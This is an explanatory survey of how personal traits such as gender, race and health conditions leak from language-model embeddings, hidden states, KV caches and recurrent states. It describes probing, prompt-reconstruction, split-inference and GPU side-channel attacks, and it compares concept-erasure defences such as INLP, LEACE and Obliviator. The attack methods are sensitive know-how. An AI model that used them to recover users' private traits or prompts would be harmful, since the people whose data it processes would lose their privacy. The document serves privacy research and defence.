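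An attacker who has only stored vectors or a model's internal activations can't use this method. Even when the text is available, a probe can have an advantage, because it works when the model refuses to answer. Kimi gave no answer for 530 of the 8,011 PRISM conversations, mostly on controversial subjects. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right gender 26% of the time when Choi and colleagues asked it an open question and 6% when they offered a list of options. Those scores are so far below chance that they probably reflect refusals more than wrong guesses. The decoder's 47% on the same model wasn't good, but it didn't need the model to answer.

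A probe can also learn patterns peculiar to the firm's own users, whereas a prompted model relies on general associations, such as the one between emojis and women. But the probe needs labels and tends to fail when the text changes form. Choi and colleagues found that linear probes trained on one kind of invented conversation did worse than the decoder on other kinds.

On PRISM traits other than gender, the decoder outperformed linear probes trained on PRISM. The decoder had an advantage because it read the hidden states of the user's whole last message, while the probe read only five tokens from one middle layer. An attacker with complete hidden states has better options than a linear probe, including the decoder, which doesn't need data from people labelled by trait.

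The two attacks need different defences. *Stop Tracking Me!* protects a text by having a language model rewrite the most revealing words. A search then tries random replacements for a short string at the end of the text, keeping those that make an attacker's model more likely to begin its answer with "I" and continue with a refusal such as "cannot". Together, the two steps cut the accuracy of the prompting attack on open models from about 50% to below 5%.

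The second step targets the reply, which a probe doesn't need. The added string also changes the hidden states, so a probe trained on ordinary messages might misread the protected ones. But an attacker with labelled vectors from protected messages could train a new probe on them, as Elazar and Goldberg did after adversarial training.

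## Who can get hold of the vectors, and does protecting one protect the rest?

The support firm sends its contractor one embedding per message, but a language model computes many other vectors while answering, and firms keep or pass on several kinds of them. A probe can fail to detect a trait in one kind and succeed with another, even when the same model computed both from the same message. Before a firm can claim that a trait is hidden, it has to know which vectors leave the model and who receives them.

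### Where the vectors go

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer. To make this possible, a firm stores an embedding of each document in a vector database, and the database's host and the analysts who work with it can read the embeddings. A firm may also log one vector per request to spot unusual requests or changes in what customers ask. The last token's hidden state is convenient for this because the model computes it anyway before it starts to write. Liu and colleagues describe both arrangements as a threat model. They don't assume that every firm shares its vectors with outsiders, and they don't report any breach.

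Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) note in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that outside safety auditors may also have access to the vectors. Hidden states from the middle and later layers can indicate that a model is making something up or that a request is malicious, so a firm may let an auditor collect them to train detectors.

Hidden states also travel between machines. The largest models don't fit on one server, so some systems run the early layers on one machine and the later layers on another, which may belong to someone else. In some designs the user's own device runs the early layers so that the text never leaves it, but the next machine still receives a hidden state for every token.

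Finally, a service keeps vectors between a user's messages to avoid processing the whole conversation again. In most models, this store, called the KV cache, holds a key vector and a value vector for each past token at each attention layer. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* reviews two attacks on these caches. In one, a provider that holds the cache recovers the user's prompt from a single layer's entries. In the other, an ordinary customer of a shared service reconstructs other customers' prompts without reading the cache, using the order in which the service answers requests to tell whether a request reused someone else's stored entries.

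| Where the vectors go | What they usually are | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Search database | One vector per text, often an average over its tokens | Database host, analysts, contractors |
| Request log | One vector per request, often the last token's hidden state | Monitoring staff, outside vendors |
| Safety audit | Hidden states from chosen layers | The auditor |
| Split inference | Every token's hidden state at one layer | Whoever runs the next layers |
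| Retained conversation | KV cache, or a fixed-size summary of the conversation | The service operator and anyone with access to its storage |

### Two vectors from one prompt

Liu and colleagues compared the vector a firm might log with the one it might store in a search database. They further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to write the part of a hospital discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. The prompt contained the rest of the discharge note but not the patient's recorded race.

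Both vectors, the last token's hidden state and the average hidden state over all tokens, came from the final layer. The probes classified patients as white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or other. The 2,500 test notes were split evenly among these groups, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

A linear probe identified race correctly about 23% of the time from the last token's state and about 32% from the average of the tokens' states, compared with 20% for guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that cues to race are scattered over many tokens of a note and that averaging collects them. The last token belongs to a marker that opens the model's turn. The model uses that token's state to predict the first word of the summary, which probably requires little of the information that distinguishes one group's notes from another's.

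They then tried to hide race in the last token's state by gradient reversal. They froze the model and trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, along with a linear adversary attached to that state. After 1,200 training steps, the linear probe predicted race from that state with 20.3% accuracy, and a small neural network did so with 20.6%. The summaries scored almost as well on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the hospital's own text, at 14.5 out of 100 compared with 14.9 after the same kind of training without an adversary.

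The probes' score on the averaged vector stayed at 32.2%. The protection did extend to the last token's state one layer earlier and to its average over the last four layers, where the probes scored at most 20.8%. It therefore covered neighbouring layers at the last token but not other positions in the text. If a firm tested only its request log and then announced that its model no longer revealed race, the claim would be wrong for its search database.

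Attaching the adversary to the averaged vector instead didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues tried this with a stronger adversary, a small neural network, at several strengths of adversarial pressure. On the patients they used to choose between model versions, the lowest accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 31.6% for the best version without any pressure.

The difference between the two vectors was even larger for gender, where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the last token's state was right 76.9% of the time, and training against an adversary lowered this to 70.0%. The same training lowered accuracy on the averaged vector only from 99.7% to 99.5%. The dataset included only notes with a "Sex" heading, so most prompts probably contained the answer. The result is still a useful warning, because ordinary documents often state such traits, and an average over all their tokens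 can preserve that information almost perfectly.

### How much there was to hide

The race signal in the last token's state was weak from the start, so its removal is hard to demonstrate. On 2,500 test notes, accuracy was 23.0% for the model trained without an adversary, with a 95% interval from 21.4% to 24.7%. The protected model's interval was 18.8% to 21.9%, so the two intervals overlap.

Other results in the paper also suggest caution, because the score varied across patient sets and runs by almost as much as it changed with protection. On the patients used to choose a version, the linear probe scored 22.3% with the same protected model, two points higher than on the test patients. In a separate comparison of methods for cleaning stored vectors, an untreated last-token state scored only 21.4%. On 1,210 notes from a second set of hospital records, the untreated state scored 21.2%, which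 is within the margin of error of guessing.

Further training undid the gain. At 2,000 steps, the linear probe's accuracy was back at 22.7% and the neural network's at 22.8%, compared with 23.0% and 21.9% for the model without an adversary. Strengthening the adversary from 0.02 to 0.50 didn't help Liu and colleagues either. The summaries' ROUGE-L score at 2,000 steps fell from 14.3 to 7.2, but the linear probe's accuracy stayed between 22.7% and 23.6%.

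Liu and colleagues interpret the return as a rebound, in which later training makes hidden information readable again. They recommend testing every saved version on held-out patients, using the exact vector that the firm will export, and keeping the version that writes the best summaries within a set limit on leakage. That is sound advice, but a simpler possible explanation for the numbers is that the leak was never more than two or three points and the version they chose looked clean on the test patients partly by luck. Their evidence that the averaged vector reveals race is much stronger, since 32% is far outside the margin of error.

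Even with a probe that is 32% accurate, an attacker wouldn't learn much about one patient. In the full dataset, white patients account for 72% of the notes, so always guessing "white" would be hard to beat. But the probe could still influence a guess or help sort thousands of patients into groups.

Keeping the vectors private wouldn't keep race out of the system's output. Liu and colleagues trained a medical language model to predict race from the summaries. It was right 29.9% of the time on the protected model's summaries and 29.8% on those written by hospital staff. Fewer than 1% of the protected model's summaries named a racial or ethnic group, so the classifier must have relied mostly on subtler cues, perhaps illnesses, medicines or social history. A simple word-count classifier did slightly better on the staff's summaries, at 32.8%.

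They also tried telling the model to stay neutral about demographics. The probe still got 23.4% with the last token's state. The summaries mentioned "race", "racial identity" or a similar term 46% of the time, because the model had picked the words up from its instructions.

Leakage varies similarly in systems that process and produce speech. Sepanta and Brutti (2026), in *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, tested successive stages of such a system for speakers' traits and emotions, and found that both the leakage and the success of masking it depended on the stage and the attribute. A recording also carries age, accent and gender in the voice, so a vector computed from it can reveal more than a transcript would.

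### Looking for a word in split inference

When several companies each run part of one model, a participant can follow every rule and still study the hidden states that pass through its machine. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, designed an attack that such a participant can carry out without labelled examples of people. The attacker needs a list of candidate words, such as ten drug names, and a way to obtain the model's hidden states for those words at the layer the attacker observes.

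The attacker compares each candidate's vector with the prompt's hidden states, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Comparing them directly fails because, at some layers, the hidden states of quite different words all point in nearly the same direction. The attacker therefore first finds the few directions that dominate the prompt's hidden states and subtracts them.

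To decide how many to subtract, the attacker measures how evenly the rest of the variation is spread. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the amounts of variation along d independent directions, the measure is

P = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

P is 1 when all the variation lies along one direction and d when it is spread evenly across all d directions. For two directions with variation of 9 and 1, P is 100/82, or about 1.2, and for two with variation of 5 each, it is 2. The attacker removes the strongest directions one by one until P, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, passes a fixed threshold.

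Long words cause another problem, because a model may split "Amoxicillin" into three tokens, "Am", "oxic" and "illin". The attacker averages the vectors of these three tokens, then averages the vectors of every run of three neighbouring tokens in the prompt. The candidate's score is the highest similarity between its average and that of any run, and the attacker picks the candidate with the highest score.

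Lyu and colleagues tested this on prescription records, airline reviews and human-rights judgments, using two sizes of GPT and the newer Qwen3-4B. The prescriptions and reviews covered ten drugs and ten countries, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 23.2%, for countries at the middle layer of Qwen3, to 99.7%, for drug names at layer 30 of the larger GPT model. Without the subtraction step, the 99.7% dropped to about 10%, no better than guessing. Drug names were easiest to identify at the deepest layers tested, but countries were easier to identify near the start of both GPT models.

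These high scores are for a different task from the contractor's. The attack identifies which of ten listed words is in the prompt, not a trait of the person who wrote it. Someone who asks whether amoxicillin is safe for a neighbour's child gets the same result as someone who takes it. If a woman never mentions her gender, the attacker can't find it with the list "woman, man", although a probe trained on other users might still infer it from her style. But many protected traits do appear in prompts as plain words, and the attacker can find those without collecting labels.

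### State that outlives the conversation

A KV cache grows with each token, so some newer models, such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Super, replace some of their attention layers with recurrent ones. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size block of numbers, called the recurrent state, and updates it after every token. An operator can delete the KV entry for a single token, but each entry in the recurrent state mixes contributions from many tokens, so there is no separate record of, say, the user's illness to remove.

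In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-2B the comments of 300 synthetic authors and tried to predict the authors' traits from 8,192 numbers, or 0.174% of the recurrent state. They chose these numbers without looking at the traits. Age predictions were off by 6.56 years on average, against 11.30 for guessing the median. Predictions of sex, relationship status and education also beat the baseline on authors who weren't in the training set.

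The comment authors were invented, so the error for real people is likely larger. The experiment also has no text baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the age signal a bag-of-words model would have found in the comments.

Another experiment tested how long private facts persist. The researchers put one of four private conditions into a conversation, trained a classifier to read it from the state, and then continued the conversation on public topics. After 24 more turns, the same classifier, without retraining, identified the right condition for 42.2% of 128 people who weren't in its training data. On control conversations with the same public turns but a different private condition, it predicted the original condition 21.1% of the time, about what guessing would give. The conversations were under 1,000 tokens long, so the result doesn't show what would remain after weeks of use.

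The leftover information also affected the model's behaviour. The researchers swapped the recurrent states of pairs of conversations that differed only in a private instruction, and left the KV cache alone. In all 384 swaps, the model's next decision shifted towards the instruction from the other conversation. Removing a fact from the visible prompt therefore doesn't remove its effect on a state that the service continues to use. Someone can read a chatbot's memory of a user and strike out a line if it is stored as text, but not if it is stored as a block of numbers.

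In a further experiment, a user with an ordinary account on a shared GPU estimated the ages of 60 synthetic authors from the GPU's total power draw alone. The average error was 9.64 years, compared with 11.33 for guessing the median age.

The researchers recommend that a service protect the state as strictly as the prompt it came from, and clear or recompute it when a session ends. If the support firm used such a model, its promise to delete messages after thirty days would have to cover the saved states too.

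### Rebuilding the whole text

Hiding a trait in a vector achieves little if an attacker can reconstruct the message from it. Song and Raghunathan tried such reconstruction in 2020, and Morris and colleagues reconstructed source text from embeddings in 2023, in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Hidden states from deep inside a large model seemed safer, because the model has mixed each word with its context over many layers.

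Dong and colleagues showed that they aren't. If the attacker has the model's weights, the attack starts with a blank input w, a list of adjustable vectors standing in for the unknown tokens. It runs w through the first l layers, written ψ_l, and measures the mismatch with the stolen hidden states h:

D = ‖ψ_l(w) − h‖².

Gradient descent then adjusts w to shrink D. At the end, the attacker replaces each adjusted vector with the real token whose input vector is closest in direction.

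This fails with deep layers because the gradients grow to around 10¹² and steer the search in the wrong direction. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote each unknown vector as a weighted mix of about 4,000 fixed directions and searched for the weights instead, limiting their size. An older method had to search for a weight for each of the more than 120,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

The attack rebuilt a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle-layer hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. This score combines the share of the prompt's tokens that the attacker recovered with the share of recovered tokens that were correct. Some mistakes were close to the original, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". The reconstruction of a shorter message, written to a mental-health service, contained the words "I am pregnant" and references to the writer's husband,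 so an attacker would not need a probe to infer the writer's gender.

An attacker without the weights can train a second model to turn hidden states back into text. Dong and colleagues did this with hidden states they collected by running their own texts through the target model. They reconstructed prompts of about 1,000 tokens with an F1 score of up to 81.6. The attack works best if the attacker's texts resemble the victim's. When trained on general requests, the second model did well on mental-health messages but couldn't produce meaningful text from programming questions. Storing the target model's weights with fewer bits, as many firms do to save memory, barely reduced the quality of the reconstruction.

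Both attacks need a hidden state for every token, which a partner in split inference receives. Removing gender from the states would do little to protect the writer from such a partner if the rest of the text could still be reconstructed, because it can reveal the writer's pregnancy, illness, employer and sometimes name. Dong and colleagues conclude that firms should protect the whole computation, for instance by running it inside processors that keep the machine's owner from reading the data.

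A contractor with one vector per message is in a weaker position, because nobody has yet shown how to rebuild a long message from a single average or a single last-token state. Hiding a trait in that vector can therefore make a real difference, though perhaps not a permanent one. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely give different last-token states, and in their tests the distances between those states grew with depth in GPT-2 Small. Their proof covers ordinary gradient descent. It doesn't strictly cover adversarial training or vectors that a firm rounds before storing them, and they note that rounding can give two prompts the same vector. But nothing in adversarial training obviously forces two patients' notes onto the same vector. When a probe scores 20.3% on the protected state, race is hard to read for the two kinds of probe that Liu and colleagues trained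 on 20,000 labelled notes, but the state may still determine every word of the note.

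## Can a trait be erased from finished vectors?

A firm that buys embeddings from a commercial service can't retrain the model behind them, so it can't use adversarial training. But before passing the finished vectors on, it can apply concept erasure, which transforms them so that nobody can predict a chosen trait from them. The support firm would need to know the gender of some users to work out the edit. It could then apply the same edit to every embedding, including those of users whose gender it doesn't know.

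Most early work tried to erase traits so that linear probes could not detect them. Researchers developed two approximate methods before finding an exact one in 2023.

### Deleting directions

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues published iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It starts by fitting a linear probe with weights w to predict the trait. It then removes from each vector r the part that lies along w:

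r ← r − (w·r / ‖w‖²) w.

Deleting the probe's direction w from each user's vector r makes w·r zero, so this probe gives the same answer for all users. A new probe may still find the trait along a different direction. The method therefore fits another probe to the edited vectors, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than guessing.

This can destroy more than the trait. In the earlier example, each of the four users has one number for gendered style and one for subject. The women are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the men are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The widest-margin probe adds the two numbers, so INLP first deletes the direction (1, 1). That moves one woman and one man to (0, 0), the other woman to (2, −2), and the other man to (−2, 2). Gender is still partly readable, so INLP also deletes (1, −1). This moves all four users to (0, 0), erasing the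 subject along with gender.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found something similar with real vectors. In *LEACE*, they used INLP to erase words' parts of speech from the 768-dimensional hidden states of BERT, a 2018 language model. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a probe still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech. They also tried to erase gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. INLP had to delete several dozen directions and change the vectors a good deal before gender probes stopped working.

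In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the rounds with a contest. Their method, R-LACE, fixes the number of directions to delete and searches for the projection P that leaves the best possible linear probe as badly off as possible:

max over P, min over w and b, of the average loss of the probe w·(Pr) + b.

R-LACE resembles adversarial training, but the vectors are already finished, the adversary is always a linear classifier, and the method can only remove directions from the vectors. In the biography test, it brought the accuracy of gender probes close to chance with a small edit. It uses gradient descent, which took roughly a hundred times as long as the formula that Belrose and colleagues derived.

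### Equal averages

Belrose and colleagues asked when vectors are safe from every linear probe. Under their strict definition, linear guardedness, no linear predictor of the trait has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their two losses. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, but the error rate isn't convex.

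They proved that vectors have this property exactly when every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because the loss is convex and the probe is linear. Since the loss is convex, any linear probe's average loss over the women is at least the loss at their average score. Since the probe is linear, that average score is its score for the women's average vector. The same holds for the men. If the two average vectors are identical, the probe's total loss is therefore at least that of a constant probe that gives everyone that one score.

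For the converse, start with a probe that ignores the vector and gives everyone the probability π, the share of women. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is then

π(1 − π)(μ_men − μ_women),

where the μs are the two groups' average vectors. If the averages differ, the slope isn't zero. Moving the weights a little towards μ_women − μ_men lowers the loss, so the constant guess wasn't the best linear probe.

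The theorem lets us compare two averages instead of searching over all probes. It also shows that a much simpler edit than INLP is enough. Deleting the single direction δ, the difference between the two average vectors, makes the averages equal. Belrose and colleagues point out that several methods published around the same time, including mean projection, already achieve linear guardedness this way. For the four users, the women's average is (2, 0) and the men's is (−2, 0), so mean projection deletes the style number and keeps the subject number.

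### The smallest edit

Many edits make the averages equal, including replacing every vector with zeros. Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. Their solution, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), is

r′ = r − W⁺ P W (r − μ).

Here μ is the average of all vectors. W is a "whitening" matrix, which rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and their numbers are uncorrelated. P picks out the directions in the whitened space that correlate with the trait, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a trait with two values, the formula reduces to

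r′ = r − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. Every vector moves along δ, and the part in brackets determines how far.

For the four users, that distance makes the new style number equal to minus the subject number. The women end up at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the men at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Style and subject are negatively correlated among these users, so LEACE can use the subject number to partly recover the original style number. This can't bring gender back because the subject number has the same average for women and men. The average squared change is 4, compared with 5 for replacing the style number with zero.

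Mean projection is an orthogonal projection, which moves each point to the nearest point in the remaining space. Earlier work had assumed that erasure should always use this kind of projection. LEACE is an oblique projection, which moves points at a slant. Linear guardedness determines which directions a projection must delete but not where the points end up, so LEACE can keep them closer to the original vectors. If the firm knew every user's gender, it could make an even smaller edit by subtracting the average vector for the user's gender from each user's vector and adding the overall average.

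In the biography test, LEACE brought logistic regression probes for gender down to chance by deleting one direction. A profession classifier was 79.3% accurate on the original vectors and 77.3% on the edited ones. For each profession, Belrose and colleagues also measured the gap between the shares of women and men whom the classifier labelled correctly. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. LEACE had made the average vectors for women and men equal, but the averages for female and male surgeons could still differ, and the refitted classifier probably used such differences.

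### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose group A's members are at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and group B's are at (1, 3) and (1, −3), with equal numbers at each point. The group averages are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so LEACE deletes the first one. The remaining coordinate, t, is 1 or −1 for group A and 3 or −3 for group B. Both groups average zero on t, so t is linearly guarded.

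The nonlinear rule "the absolute value of t is above 2" still classifies everyone correctly. Even the linear rule "t is above 2" is right for all of group A and half of group B, or 75% of people. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to convex losses, because the error rate isn't convex. A logistic probe with the score t − 2 has an average loss of 1.42, about twice the 0.69 of a constant guess, because it assigns a high probability to the wrong group for people at −3. Training would therefore set the weight on t to zero, and the probe would do no better than a constant guess. An attacker who counted errors at different thresholds would still find the leak.

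Accuracy can also exceed 75%. Suppose everyone in group A is at 0, while 99 of every 100 people in group B are at 1 and the other is at −99. Both groups average zero, and a threshold at 0.5 is right for 99.5% of people when the groups are equally large. Real vectors rarely have such extreme outliers, and the accuracy of linear probes on BERT did fall to chance in the biography test, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that result.

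For the same reason, linear guardedness doesn't ensure equal treatment. It makes the average of any linear score the same for both groups, but decisions usually depend on whether a score passes a threshold. If the support firm's program gave priority to complaints with t above 2, it would favour half of group B and nobody in group A.

A classifier with several categories can expose the trait too. Suppose the firm sorts complaints by giving "billing" the score t, "delivery" the score −t and "other" a fixed score of 2, then choosing the highest. Everyone in group A goes to "other", and everyone in group B goes to billing or delivery, so the category alone reveals each person's group. According to Belrose and colleagues, Ravfogel and colleagues showed in 2023 that the probabilities from a logistic regression with several classes can leak erased information to a second classifier trained on them.

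Later layers of a language model can also make the trait readable by a linear probe again. A layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can compute max(0, t) + max(0, −t), which is the absolute value of t. That is 1 for group A and 3 for group B, so a linear probe on the next layer is always right. If a firm edits the hidden states at one layer and logs those from a later one, the theorem doesn't cover the logged vectors.

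Belrose and colleagues' remedy is to apply LEACE at every layer in turn. They fit an edit for the first layer, run the edited states through the next layer, fit a new edit there, and so on. Fitting all the edits to the unedited model and then applying them together may not work, because each edit changes the states that later layers receive. They tested the procedure on parts of speech, which language models rely on heavily. Erasing them from LLaMA 7B raised its error at predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. A trait such as the writer's gender should matter less to a model's predictions, but they didn't test one, and they leave narrower concepts to future work.

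### People who weren't in the sample

LEACE uses each group's average vector, which a firm has to estimate from a sample. After the edit, the groups' averages are exactly equal within that sample, but how close they are for people outside it depends on how accurate the estimates were.

As a simplified example of the problem, suppose an embedding has 1,000 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the women's and men's average vectors are a distance of 1 apart. The best possible linear probe would be right 69% of the time. In this case LEACE amounts to deleting the direction between the two averages. If the firm estimates the averages from fifty women and fifty men, the estimated difference is off by about 0.2 in each number. Over 1,000 numbers, the errors form a vector about 6.3 long (0.2 × √1,000), while the true difference is 1 long. The firm therefore deletes a direction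 that is nearly all noise, and about 99% of the true gap remains. An attacker with 20,000 labels would be right about 68% of the time before the edit and 67% after it.

If the firm also had 20,000 labels, about 41% of the gap would remain, and an attacker with another 20,000 would be right about 55% of the time. Real embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the result for any particular model. But the firm is at risk whenever the attacker has many more labels than it had. This is plausible in a hospital, where Liu and colleagues expect insiders to have thousands of labels.

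The sample also matters for auditing. If the firm trains a logistic probe on the same users that it used to fit the edit, the theorem guarantees that the probe will not detect the trait, however much the vectors reveal about other users. The firm has to train and test its probe on users who were not in that sample.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, work with images and sound instead of text, and they claim zero linear leakage only for the sample used to fit the projection. They say a fixed projection can fail if the encoder keeps training, because the encoder can learn to encode the trait in directions the projection doesn't remove. So they refit the projection every five passes through the data.

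In a test on photographs, the task was to detect smiles and the protected trait was the person's sex. Refitting the projection kept smile accuracy at 86.3%, compared with 60.7% when the researchers fitted it once to the finished encoder. The linear attacker did slightly better against the refitted version, at 53.8% compared with 50.2%. But refitting may not explain the privacy, because the neural network attacker's accuracy stayed at 55.3% when the researchers switched off every privacy component, including the projections. The support firm faces a similar problem if its supplier updates the embedding model, since an edit fitted to the old vectors doesn't apply to the new ones.

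### Matching whole distributions

To stop attackers who can use nonlinear probes, a method must make the two groups' vectors alike in every respect, not just on average. One approach also equalises the averages of functions of the numbers, such as their squares. In the example, the average of t² is 1 for group A and 9 for group B, so this would catch the leak. But the attacker can then use a function that the defender left out. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, in a paper discussed below, make this criticism of earlier methods that equalise the averages of a much larger set of functions.

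Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compare entire distributions instead. They use a similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The distance between groups A and B is

(average k within A) + (average k within B) − 2 × (average k between A and B).

This distance is zero only if the two distributions are the same. With σ = 1, it is about 0.93 for the groups at ±1 and ±3, even though they have the same average. Their method, LEOPARD, uses gradient descent to search for a projection that keeps a chosen number of directions and minimizes this distance. In a stronger version, they first apply a form of LEACE to remove the linear signal.

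They tested LEOPARD on the biographies, again with BERT's vectors. Before erasure, their attackers predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy, and a classifier predicted profession with 80.0%. When LEOPARD kept 150 directions, gender accuracy fell to 55.9%, where guessing gives 53.5%, and profession accuracy fell to 65.5%. Keeping 50 directions lowered both to 54.1%. LEOPARD did worse on dialect. On the tweets from the African American English corpus, it cut the attacker's accuracy from 88.0% to 57.2% and sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older methods, FaRM and KRaM, which transform the vectors with neural networks, cut the attacker's accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%.

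The attackers in these tests were standard neural networks from a popular software library, and stronger attackers can give different results. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) trained ten attackers against each method and reported the accuracy of the best one. Three were neural networks with two hidden layers, and seven were support vector machines, which classify a new vector by its similarity to labelled examples. Even after the best earlier method in each test was applied, the strongest attacker predicted the trait 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than guessing.

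They also describe a case in which the choice of attacker determined whether gender seemed to be erased. They trained a deep network to erase it in a single step, and their neural network attackers then did no better than chance, but a support vector machine was right about 80% of the time. After they reduced the number of dimensions, retrained neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. Gender had still been present, but in a form that was hard for the networks to learn.

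Their own method, Obliviator, works in rounds. In each round, a small network transforms the vectors so that smooth functions of the result correlate as little as possible with the trait but still correlate strongly with the original vectors. A further step rewrites the result to make the useful information easier to keep in the next round. The method can also use labels for the permitted task, if available, to decide what to preserve. Obliviator brought the strongest of the ten attackers to about chance on both the biographies and the tweets. Akbari and colleagues also tried deeper networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees, and these did no better than the original attackers.

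They could also track how much accuracy and time each step of erasure took. On tweets where dialect and sentiment were unrelated, lowering the attacker's accuracy on dialect to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy only from 75.4% to 74.5%. The loss was about 15 points when 80% of the happy tweets came from one dialect group. The last part of the signal is by far the slowest to remove. With BERT's vectors for the biographies, reducing gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, and reducing it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

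### A guarantee with conditions

Ravfogel, who worked on all three linear methods, is also a co-author of a recent attempt at a guarantee against any attacker. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train two small networks together. An encoder e turns each vector r into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder d tries to rebuild r from the code and the person's true trait c. Training minimises

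‖r − d(e(r), c)‖² + λ · D(e(r), c),

where D measures how strongly the code depends on the trait. The decoder receives the trait separately, so the encoder has no need to store it. Whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the vector has to be in the code. The firm would release only the code.

They prove that if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and the code is exactly independent of the trait, then no attacker can learn anything about the trait from the code, and no other fixed transformation that completely hides the trait keeps more information about the original vector. The first result follows directly from the assumed independence, so the theorem's main contribution is the second. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the vector's content is independent of the trait, which is false if, for example, gender correlates with profession.

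LEACE uses a formula that meets its condition exactly on the sample. Simai and colleagues train their model to approach theirs, and they state that training may not reach it. The evidence that a particular set of codes hides gender therefore still comes from attackers failing to predict it. In their main comparison, they used networks with five hidden layers as attackers, trained each one three times and kept the best result. They also trained each erasure method five times and reported the run with the best balance of usefulness and leakage, which makes every method look better than it typically performs.

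The gain in usefulness is still large. The table compares methods on BERT's vectors for the biographies, with accuracies in percent. Always guessing "man" would be right about 54% of the time.

| Method | Attacker | Gender | Profession | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small neural network | 99.4 | 80.0 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEACE | Linear probe | Chance | 77.3 | Belrose and colleagues |
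| KRaM | Small neural network | 56.4 | 51.4 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 directions | Small neural network | 55.9 | 65.5 | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | Five-layer network | About 56 | About 56 | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | Five-layer network | About 56 | About 61 | Simai and colleagues |
| Encoder and decoder | Five-layer network | About 56 | About 74 | Simai and colleagues |

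LEACE appears to lose the least task accuracy only because it was tested against the weakest attacker. The Obliviator figures come from researchers who developed a competing method. With a newer model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, the encoder and decoder kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but the attacker still predicted gender correctly about 63% of the time, well above chance.

Attackers may also know how the firm edited the vectors. Simai and colleagues tested this kind of attack on methods that shift and rescale one group's vectors to resemble the other's, using hidden states from prompts labelled toxic or harmless. Probes identified toxic prompts with 86.8% accuracy before any edit and 71.3% after one of these methods, MiMiC. MiMiC's formula is reversible, and when they undid the edit and trained new probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%. LEACE deletes a direction, so attackers cannot reverse it this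 way.

### The price of hiding everything

Perfect erasure is always possible, since a firm can replace every vector with zeros. How much it can keep is a question for information theory. Let X be the original vector, C the trait and Z the erased version, computed from X by a fixed rule. Simai and colleagues show that if Z is independent of C, then

I(X;Z) ≤ H(X|C) = H(X) − I(X;C).

To erase a trait, a firm therefore has to lose only the information that the vector held about it. For gender, that is at most one bit, a tiny part of what an embedding can hold.

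In the two-group example, a firm can reach this limit. The four equally likely points hold two bits of information, one of which is the group. Releasing only the sign of t preserves the other bit and reveals nothing about group membership, because the sign is positive for half of each group. No linear method would find this edit, because taking the sign isn't linear.

For some distributions, a fixed rule can erase the trait only by discarding all the information in the vectors. Suppose group A has two equally likely vectors and group B has three. Under a fixed rule, the frequency of each output must be a multiple of a half in group A and of a third in group B. Only 0 and 1 satisfy both conditions, so everyone must get the same output. A firm can keep some information by using a random rule with two outputs. The rule assigns one of group A's vectors to each output, does the same with two of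 group B's vectors, and sends group B's third vector to either output with equal probability. Each output then occurs half the time in both groups. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) studied the general conditions that the data and the erasure rule must meet for a firm to reach the limits of perfect erasure.

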